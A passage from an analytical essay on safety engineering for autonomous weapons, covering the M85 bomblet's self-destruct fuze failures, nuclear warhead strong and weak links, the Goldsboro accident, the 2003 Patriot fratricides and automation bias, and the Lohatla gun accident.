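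| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless. Bunn thought this implausible, because experienced people around the world use large guard forces. He also pointed out that adding guards can reduce risk. A single traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably would not be, and a larger force can require that nobody handle a critical task alone. He thought Sagan had warned that more guards might do harm but had not shown that they do. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

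Ghaffarzadegan later built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, infiltration of the guard force made security decline, and shirking made the decline worse. Greater risk-taking did not cause a decline by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. Because Ghaffarzadegan chose the equations to represent Sagan's hypotheses, the simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but provides little evidence about real guards.

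For weapons, the most useful part of Sagan's argument may be the formula for the engines, which implies that a safeguard is worth adding if it prevents more accidents than it causes. A pin that can only block a trigger easily passes that test, but a remote abort system might not if an enemy could break into the weapon through its radio link.

### Self-destruct fuzes in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet with about 44 grams of explosive, and an artillery shell scatters 49 of them over an area up to 200 metres across. Each bomblet should explode when it hits the ground. Duds can kill farmers and children years later, so the designers added a second fuze that should destroy the bomblet after a short delay if the impact fuze fails.

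Several manufacturers and governments claimed that this kept the dud rate below 1%. When British forces fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that an explosives expert who worked there remembered finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four. That rate would have left 4,000 to 8,000 duds.

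Better evidence came from Lebanon, where Israel used the M85 in its 2006 war with Hezbollah. Specially trained clearance teams searched several strike sites. At the three sites where they could calculate a failure rate, it was at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The M85 was more than ten times as likely to fail as its makers claimed.

Three sites are a small sample, and King and colleagues could examine only places where somebody had already reported unexploded bomblets. The study's publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, was also campaigning against the weapons. But the choice of sites alone does not easily explain the results. At another site, the teams found at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. At a failure rate of 1%, it would have taken about 40 shells to leave that many duds, and the teams saw no sign of so many shells. The researchers also left out duds from shells that had failed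 to open properly, although these are just as dangerous to people who live nearby.

The main explanation is a common-cause failure. The two fuzes seemed to give each bomblet two independent chances to explode, but both depended on the same arming step, in which a small slide has to move into place. Some bomblets were damaged as they left the shell, some had lost the ribbon that helps to arm them, and others had collided in the air or been hit by fragments from another bomblet's explosion. If the damage came before the slide moved, neither fuze could work.

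In a hypothetical example, if the impact fuze fails 5% of the time and the self-destruct fuze independently fails 10% of the time, only 0.5% of bomblets become duds. But if 9% of bomblets never arm, the share of duds rises to about 9.5%, and even a perfect self-destruct fuze could not bring it below 9%.

Testing had shown little sign of this. Testers usually fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works best, so the self-destruct fuze was rarely needed. Conditions in Lebanon were also rather favourable, with fairly new ammunition, professional gun crews and mostly hard ground.

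The extra fuze may still have helped. Clearance officials put the overall dud rate in Lebanon at about 25%, and most of the bomblets there were older American types with no self-destruct fuze. King and colleagues accept that the M85 did significantly better than these, but they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the fuze rather than from newer and better manufacture.

Two of Sagan's concerns seem relevant here. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* warns that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make bomblets less predictable, and so more dangerous to clear. The claimed dud rate of 1% also served as an argument for continuing to use the weapon. Even if the claim had been true, and the rate had held for all of the roughly 4 million bomblets fired into Lebanon, about 40,000 would have been duds.

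### Nuclear warheads

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* objects that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering method, redundancy. Nuclear warheads are the strongest evidence for that objection. No country is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion in more than 80 years, although bombers have crashed, missiles have exploded in their silos and bombs have burned.

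Since 1968 the United States has set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion from its warheads. In normal conditions, the chance that a warhead explodes prematurely with a nuclear yield must be below one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, it must be below one in a million. If the ordinary explosive around the nuclear material is set off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than about two kilograms of TNT must also be below one in a million.

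A modern American design tries to meet the limits for crashes and fires in the following way:

1. **A barrier isolates the parts that matter.** The components that can detonate the warhead sit inside a region that electrical energy can't enter, whether it comes from lightning, a damaged cable or the warhead's own battery.
2. **Strong links control the way in.** These are very tough switches that stay open in a crash or a fire. There are normally two of them, in series. One closes in response to a signal that represents a human decision to use the weapon, and the other in response to the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's long acceleration.
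3. **Each strong link needs a unique signal.** An ordinary switch might respond to any stray voltage, but a strong link responds only to a particular pattern of pulses. A pattern of 24 long or short pulses has about 16.8 million possible forms, and the designers choose one that accidents are very unlikely to imitate. A wrong pulse locks the switch.
4. **Weak links fail first.** A part that the warhead needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, sits close to the strong links and stops working at a lower temperature. In a fire, the warhead becomes a dud before the strong links can fail.

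A fire is a common cause of failure because it heats all the parts at once, so three identical switches could fail together. The designers therefore designed the weak link to fail before the barrier does, so that the same heat that threatens the barrier also disables the weapon.

Engineers can't burn 3 million warheads to prove a rate of one in a million, so warhead safety relies as far as possible on simple physical properties. For example, engineers can measure the temperature at which a capacitor fails, and a hotter fire won't make it work again. Such properties let them reason from a few tests to many cases, as they can with a bridge but mostly can't with software.

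The accident record alone is weak evidence that a nuclear explosion is as unlikely as one in a million per accident. An official American list includes 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, that gives 95% confidence only that the chance is below about one in 11 per accident. Some of the weapons did not contain their nuclear cores, and most of the accidents happened before strong and weak links entered service in the late 1970s, so they hardly tested the modern design. The one-in-a-million figure rests on engineering analysis, which could have missed something.

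The safeguards also haven't prevented every kind of harm. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosive in some of their bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber leaked fuel and broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight men on board died. The aircraft was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly 4 million tons of TNT.

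As the aircraft came apart, it released one bomb much as a crew would have. The parachute opened, and the bomb went through several of its arming steps. A cockpit switch was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode. The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke up in a muddy field. Investigators found its arming switch in the "armed" position, but they concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and damaged the contacts needed for detonation.

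In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety work at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident and concluded that only a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit could plausibly have armed the bomb as the aircraft broke up, and that this type of bomb was therefore not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. The opposing view is that the switch prevented an explosion in exactly the circumstances it was meant for.

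How close the accident came to a nuclear explosion depends on how likely the last switch was to fail in those conditions, which can't be worked out by counting the safeguards that failed. Both sides can therefore accept the same facts and still disagree. The people of Goldsboro were fairly safe even with one switch left if its chance of failing was one in 10,000, but very lucky if it was one in ten. Nobody knows the figure, and the switch's record on ordinary flights would be a poor guide to its behaviour in a bomber that was breaking apart.

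The accident also shows why several of the bomb's safeguards gave less protection than their number suggested. They responded to events that normally follow a deliberate release, such as a pin being pulled out and a parachute opening. When the aircraft broke up, it set off the same kinds of events and defeated several safeguards at once. Unique signals address this weakness because a falling bomber can pull out a pin but is very unlikely to produce the right pattern of 24 pulses.

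### What could carry over to weapons that choose targets

Much of the warhead design would suit an autonomous weapon before it is activated. A strong link could keep power from the firing circuit until a commander sends a unique signal, and another could stay open until the weapon has been launched. These switches could work independently of the targeting computer, so a bug in the computer could not close them.

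A weak link could also limit how long a weapon stays dangerous. Suppose a drone's firing circuit runs on a separate battery that lasts two hours. A software failure might well disable a software timer, but it could not make the battery last longer. Designers would have to avoid the mistake of the M85 and make sure that damage that makes the drone malfunction doesn't also disable the safeguard. A battery is better in this respect than a self-destruct charge because it only has to run down, whereas the charge has to detonate at the right moment.

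These methods don't help a weapon identify its target. A warhead's designers can choose an arming signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce, but no designer controls how an enemy tank appears to a sensor. The tank's crew may cover it with branches, and a farmer's tractor may look much like a tank in an infrared image.

Friendly forces can identify themselves by transmitting a code, as military aircraft do. The correct code is a good reason not to shoot at an aircraft, but a missing code proves very little. The aircraft may be hostile, a friendly jet with a broken transponder, or an airliner that never carried a military one.

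Designers could require two different recognisers to agree, or an operator to approve, before the weapon fires. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that a second recogniser would help, but by much less than multiplying the error rates implies, especially if both learned from the same pictures. Different sensors would probably share fewer mistakes. A radar and a heat-sensing camera won't be confused by the same patch of paint, but both may detect a large, warm metal vehicle without revealing that it is full of refugees.

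A warhead also spends nearly all its life in a state where any explosion would be an error, so its safeguards can block everything during that time. An automatic air-defence gun has to be ready to fire within seconds, perhaps for weeks at a time, and its crew has deliberately closed the switches that would prevent it from firing if left open. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a warhead that nobody has ordered to explode. The warhead's design doesn't show how to achieve a similar rate in a gun that is cleared to fire and calculates several times a second whether to do so.

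## Human supervision as a safeguard

Once a weapon is cleared to fire, the main safeguard left is often a person who can refuse or stop an attack. Governments rely heavily on this safeguard when they promise to keep a human in the loop. How well it works depends on what the person is assigned to do and whether they can do it.

### Three roles

Scharre separates three roles that people play when a weapon attacks. An essential operator does work that the weapon can't do by itself, such as steering it. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A fail-safe watches for failures or changed circumstances and steps in to stop or alter the attack.

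One person can play all three roles. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a spot in Serbia where headquarters believed there was a mobile radar. A crew member steered the weapon using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing anyone could identify as a radar.

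A person can also fill some of these roles without filling the others. A bomb that steers itself by satellite needs no essential operator after release, but the crew could still act as moral agents and fail-safes if they could see the target and call off the attack. Engineers are steadily automating the operator's work, often with better accuracy, so the promise of a human in the loop increasingly concerns the other two roles. This section is mostly about the fail-safe because that role matters most for accidents.

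A person needs five things to serve as a fail-safe:

- **Information** that doesn't all come from the system that may be failing. The F-15E's crew had a picture of the target as well as the coordinates from headquarters.
- **Time** to notice the problem and act on it.
- **Understanding** of what the weapon is doing and of what would be normal. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of five American missiles because he thought a real first strike would be much larger.
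- **Means** of stopping the weapon. The Enterprise's crew work out the planet killer's rules fairly quickly, but for most of the episode they have nothing that can stop it.
- **Authority** to stop it, and reason to think that their superiors will support them if they do.

A supervisor who lacks any one of these can be useless. The means are easy to overlook. Scharre notes that people supervise today's automatic defensive weapons from the same ship, base or vehicle, so the controls are wired in and somebody can physically disable the weapon. A supervisor hundreds of kilometres away depends on software and a communications link, and whatever makes the weapon fail might disable them too.

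### The Tornado

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and people were involved in both decisions. The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, puts the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait). Scharre gives 24 March, which seems to be a mistake.

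The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. When it was at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

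The inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which were faults or decisions that predated the flight:

- **The software's criteria were too broad.** They covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- **The Tornado's transponder had a fault.** It passed a test on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The likeliest cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft with a dead transponder, but the airmen didn't know that theirs was dead.
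- **The battery was nearly cut off.** Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. It also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- **The crew's training did not prepare them to doubt the warning.** They had practised recognising generic threats, not spotting false alarms or the particular threats that Iraq posed.

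The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The three systems that failed in the accident, the software, IFF and the human, don't seem to have been independent, although Scharre calls them "separate, independent systems". The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one criterion for classifying a track as a hostile missile, and the inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then had a missile symbol and no IFF reply, which looked like two pieces of evidence, although the missing reply had helped to produce the symbol. They needed evidence that did not depend on IFF, such as a message from headquarters that two Tornados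 were on their way home.

The second type of IFF might not have supplied it. If the power supply had failed, the transponder may well have been unable to answer either type of query.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the existing rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The transponder was certainly part of the cause, but some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and aircraft also have to survive those failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq. It said the same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

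### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders changed the procedure, apparently because they wanted a second check before each shot. The batteries kept their computers in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of the human side of both accidents, describes the change in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

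On 2 April a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. He either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The battery fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to UPI (2003), White's last e-mail home named American Patriot missiles among his main worries.

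If the missile track was false, it is unclear why the Patriot interceptor hit a real aircraft. Scharre suggests that the interceptor's seeker may have picked up the F/A-18 because it happened to be nearby. This is possible, since MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot interceptor carries its own radar and adjusts its course in flight. Investigators had not settled the matter.

Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident that it was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how they had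 confused a jet with a much faster missile.

These accounts differ on whether the track was an aircraft or a phantom, and on whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board, which heard briefings on the investigations, said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains the launch better, but Central Command's summary was written closer to the event. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a third description, taken from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

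In each version the human check was weaker than it looked. In Hawley's account, the director thought he would have another chance to decide, but the new procedure had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. In Central Command's account, three groups of people agreed, but they were presumably looking at similar equipment and had heard one another's reports, so their agreement was much less reliable than three independent sightings would have been.

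The investigators also disagreed about blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### One pair of accidents, two very different rates

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were fratricides. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), and the Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries, which it reasoned could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

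| Two fratricides compared with | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriots | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Every possible pairing of a sortie with a battery | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

The last row is a rough estimate. The batteries were spread over eight countries, so most flights never came near most of them, but a battery could also track the same aircraft many times. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists only 54 batteries, and using that count makes the rate about 1 in 1.1 million.

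All these rates are correct, but they answer different questions. The 18% is the chance that a target was friendly, given that a Patriot fired at it. A pilot about to take off would care more about the chance that a Patriot would shoot down his aircraft, which was about 1 in 20,500 per sortie. (Two accidents are too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000.)

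The 18% also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If the Patriots had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of the engagements would have been fratricides, although the system would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. With only nine missiles, keeping fratricides to 1% of engagements would have required no more than about one mistake in 450,000 sorties, 22 times lower than the actual rate.

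The crews' habits were badly suited to the war. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A warning that would almost certainly be right during a mass attack was therefore much more likely to be wrong there, even if the software was equally accurate in both cases.

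### Why the crews trusted the software

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it. Hawley was told that the engagement rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, but the Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks.

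Hawley's early research supported the view that the Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the system entered service in the 1980s, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle every step. The Army was very pleased with the results, despite the failure at Dhahran and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

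Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, explains why Patriot crews were poorly prepared to supervise the system. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and the operators' training did not cover it. Crews learned by rote drill, the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Army investigators concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

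According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

Hawley saw this as a case of automation bias, which needn't involve laziness or stupidity. If the software is right in every drill, an operator can get a perfect score by approving all its recommendations, and checking them only takes longer. The drills then reward operators for approving without checking, which makes them useless as a safeguard when the software is wrong.

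Suppose software mistakes friendly aircraft for enemies 100 times during a war. If operators examine each alarm properly and wrongly approve 10%, the weapon attacks 10 friendly aircraft. If they trust the software and approve 90%, it attacks 90. A human is in the loop in both cases, and the two groups of operators might perform equally well in drills without false alarms. To measure how well the human safeguard works, testers would have to deliberately give crews wrong recommendations and count how many they reject. The Defense Science Board recommended something similar in a passage quoted by Hawley, which called for training on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

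Better training may not be enough. The general who commissioned Hawley's study asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his later paper, Hawley argued that people are very poor at watching an automatic system and stepping in when it goes wrong. He became less optimistic about such systems over his 35 years of working with them.

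### Mistakes that people make themselves

Human supervision may be a poor safeguard against software errors, and people also make errors of their own. In the third Patriot incident of 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft, because he believed it was an enemy missile site. He destroyed the radar, but nobody was hurt. The pilot had misidentified the battery just as badly as a Patriot computer had misidentified the Tornado.

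*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a first-hand account of a mistake that involved no autonomous weapon. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. As in Central Command's account of the F/A-18, several reports agreed but were all wrong.

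Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have helped him. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to judge whether someone crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as high altitude, the open ocean or structured airspace.

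The Patriot accidents count against that last exception. UPI reports that coalition aircraft flew along "airborne highways", and the Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its base. This was about as structured as wartime airspace gets, but the structure didn't help because the battery lacked the information to use it.

Human mistakes can be hard to separate from design mistakes. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both this disaster and the Patriot fratricides partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also discusses the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation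 software. In its own review, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment.

Hawley makes the same argument about the Patriot. Its operators gradually became supervisors as engineers added automation over 25 years, but nobody properly worked out which tasks were left for them or whether they could do them. So listing "human error" among the causes of an accident doesn't establish that the weapon would have done better without the human. The Tornado's crew would still have died if the battery had fired automatically on the same classification.

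### Approving targets that software suggests

The Patriot crew had a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. Officers planning air strikes usually have more time for each decision, which makes software that suggests targets look safer, but a longer list of targets leaves less time for each one. An officer approving 40 targets in an eight-hour shift can spend 12 minutes on each. If better software produces 960 targets in the same shift, the officer has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to confirm that the coordinates match the photograph but not to find out whether a warehouse has since become a shelter for refugees.

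Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning is consistent with the experience of 2003, although it is testimony rather than a measurement of how often officers approve bad targets.

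The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, earlier in 2026 has also become part of the debate. It would be evidence of automation bias only if an investigation established that software suggested the target and that the people who approved it relied on the suggestion. An old map or a human analyst's mistake can also put a school on a target list, and those errors require different remedies than automation bias does.

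Chess gives some idea of how much time a person needs to be useful. Scharre recommends teams of humans and machines, and in 2016 he cited a form of chess in which a player consults computers before choosing a move. But he conceded that if players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may make it worse. He expected players to need more time to add anything as computers improved. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about as long to decide as those players. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess computer can see the whole board, whereas a soldier may know things that the weapon's computer doesn't. That knowledge could let a soldier add something even in 30 seconds, though a soldier without it may add little even in ten minutes.

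Armed forces can sometimes gain time by accepting more risk to their equipment. Brookings cites Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, for the idea of "tactical patience". An uncrewed vehicle that detects a possible threat can move closer and look again, because its loss would cost money but kill no one aboard. A Patriot crew who think a missile is coming towards them can't safely wait as long.

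### Did people stop the failures from repeating?

Scharre accepts that human errors contributed to both Patriot fratricides, but he argues that human involvement kept them from turning into mass fratricide. Once operators realized something had gone wrong, they could regain control and stop firing. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was rare and unlikely to recur. But the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown were more ordinary, and Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. A fully autonomous version, with nobody able to halt it, could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

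This seems right, but the evidence is weaker than it may appear. We can't compare the outcome with that of the same war fought with autonomous Patriots. The two shootdowns were about 11 days apart and had different immediate causes, so there was no rapid series of attacks for anyone to interrupt. And if Hawley's account is correct, the commanders' first attempt to prevent a repeat, putting the launchers on standby, contributed to the second accident.

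Still, the people around the Patriot learned from outside the system that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, and they were able to change the procedures even before they understood the cause. Scharre points out that the Patriot itself could not detect the mistake. If the battery had been running by itself, nothing would have led its computer to treat the next Tornado differently.

Human supervision therefore failed in the minute before a launch, when the operators had almost no information except what the system gave them and approved its mistake. It worked over the following hours and days, when commanders had news from the airfields and time to think. This slower supervision is valuable only if the weapon does limited harm in the meantime, so it suits a battery that fires occasionally much better than a weapon that can attack hundreds of targets before anybody hears about the first.

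Requiring a person to approve each shot helps here even if they approve nearly everything, because the weapon has to stop between attacks. Scharre compares this to trading halts on a stock exchange. His preferred model is C-RAM, an American system designed after the Patriot accidents to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and automatically blocks fire around them, which it can do more precisely than a person. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or a shell and presses a button to authorise the attack. The computer and the operator each do the job they are better at. However, a bored operator could presumably come to press the button as readily as the Patriot crews approved their targets.

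The Army also changed the Patriot itself. In December 2004 it announced that it had improved the software that classifies aircraft and missiles, and added satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters. According to Brookings, a later Army manual requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, and typically use the automatic one.

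That rule protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and, by most accounts, the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the software repeated these mistakes, both aircraft would fall into the categories that crews usually leave to the automatic mode.

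## The damage a weapon can do before it is stopped

Damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it, depends on how dangerous each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long people take to correct it. Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone armed with a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more harm if it failed.

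A simple formula shows how these factors combine. Let *h* be the average harm per shot, *A* the number of shots the weapon carries, *r* the number it can fire per minute, *T* the minutes from the start of the failure to its correction, and *N* the number of targets within reach that the weapon would wrongly attack. If each attack takes one shot, the damage potential is roughly

*h* × (the smallest of *A*, *r* × *T* and *N*).

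Suppose a drone carries four missiles, can fire one every five minutes and has plenty of wrong targets within reach. If its operators need ten minutes to notice the failure and stop it, it can make two wrongful attacks. If they have no radio link to it, it can make four. Doubling the ammunition would make no difference in the first case but would double the damage potential in the second. The planet killer is limited only by *N*, the number of planets in its path.

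Damage potential is an upper limit and doesn't indicate how likely a failure is. The formula also leaves out harm a weapon does without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with the point that a weapon that no longer responds to commands, like a mad guard dog, can make an area as unusable as a minefield.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at an army training centre at Lohatla in South Africa. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007) is the government's account, given to parliament by the minister of defence. Eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the line,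 and one of its two barrels fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

These figures don't quite fit together. A barrel of this type fires about 550 rounds a minute, so 15 to 20 shots should take about two seconds. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, which is time for about one shot. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. By any of these accounts, *T* was too short for a person to do much. At the normal rate of fire, a soldier who took one second to reach a switch would have been too late to stop about nine explosive shells.

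Early press reports described much heavier firing. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun had sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. Lekota said a magazine held 137 rounds, so even the longest burst in his account used only about a seventh of one. Emptying a magazine through one barrel would have taken about 15 seconds. Lekota did not explain why the burst ended when it did.

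Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a board of inquiry found a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways. The crews had set their guns to manual mode that day, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in position. Many people suspected the computerised gun's software, but according to Engelbrecht, the board and the police ruled out both a software fault and human negligence.

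Not everyone accepted that nobody had been negligent. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops seemed to have been missing, which would have kept it from turning outside its permitted arc and cut the power to its mounting. An opposition party raised a similar question about the gun's safety pins, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, and was still demanding publication of the inquiry's report after Lekota had left office. The minister's summary doesn't settle whether the gun had end-stops, which would have limited the damage without anybody having to react.

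Lohatla shows that a fast weapon can kill many people before anyone can intervene. The layout also contributed, because the gun was at the right-hand end of a line, so when it swung left it had seven other crews in front of it. Lohatla is a poor example of a machine choosing the wrong targets, since the gun wasn't choosing targets.

### The same error in four weapons

A slower weapon can also have a high damage potential if nobody can reach it for hours. Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. He supposes that the same fault makes all four mistake some friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

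- The HARM is a homing missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, and a wrong target has to be in its limited field of view during that time.
- The Harpy is a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours, looking for a radar to dive into. Its operators need to know only roughly where the radars are. It can hit only one wrong target, but they may be unable to recall it.
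- A hypothetical semi-autonomous drone searches a wide area, sends its findings to a human controller and fires a missile only at a radar the controller approves.
- A hypothetical autonomous drone searches in the same way but fires without asking. It carries several missiles, and it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

Scharre doesn't give probabilities for these cases, but made-up numbers show how much the differences matter. Suppose that for every five hours of searching, each weapon comes across an average of one object that it would mistake for an enemy radar, and that it doesn't use up its ammunition on real enemy radars first. Suppose also that each drone carries four missiles and searches for 12 hours.

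| Weapon | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| HARM | 0.015 |
| Harpy | 0.39 |
| Semi-autonomous drone, controller approves 10% of mistakes | 0.24 |
| Semi-autonomous drone, controller approves 90% of mistakes | 2.1 |
| Autonomous drone | 2.3 |

Given the same error, and assuming the same warhead, the Harpy does about 26 times as much expected harm as the HARM simply because it searches for longer. The true gap would probably be wider, since the HARM also searches a smaller area. This is why the Pentagon's directive requires limits on time and area.

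A controller who trusts the software, as the Patriot crews did, prevents few of the attacks. But if news of the first wrongful attack arrives before the second, even a careless controller can stop approving targets, which lowers the expected number of attacks from 2.1 to about 0.9. Nobody can stop the autonomous drone this way.

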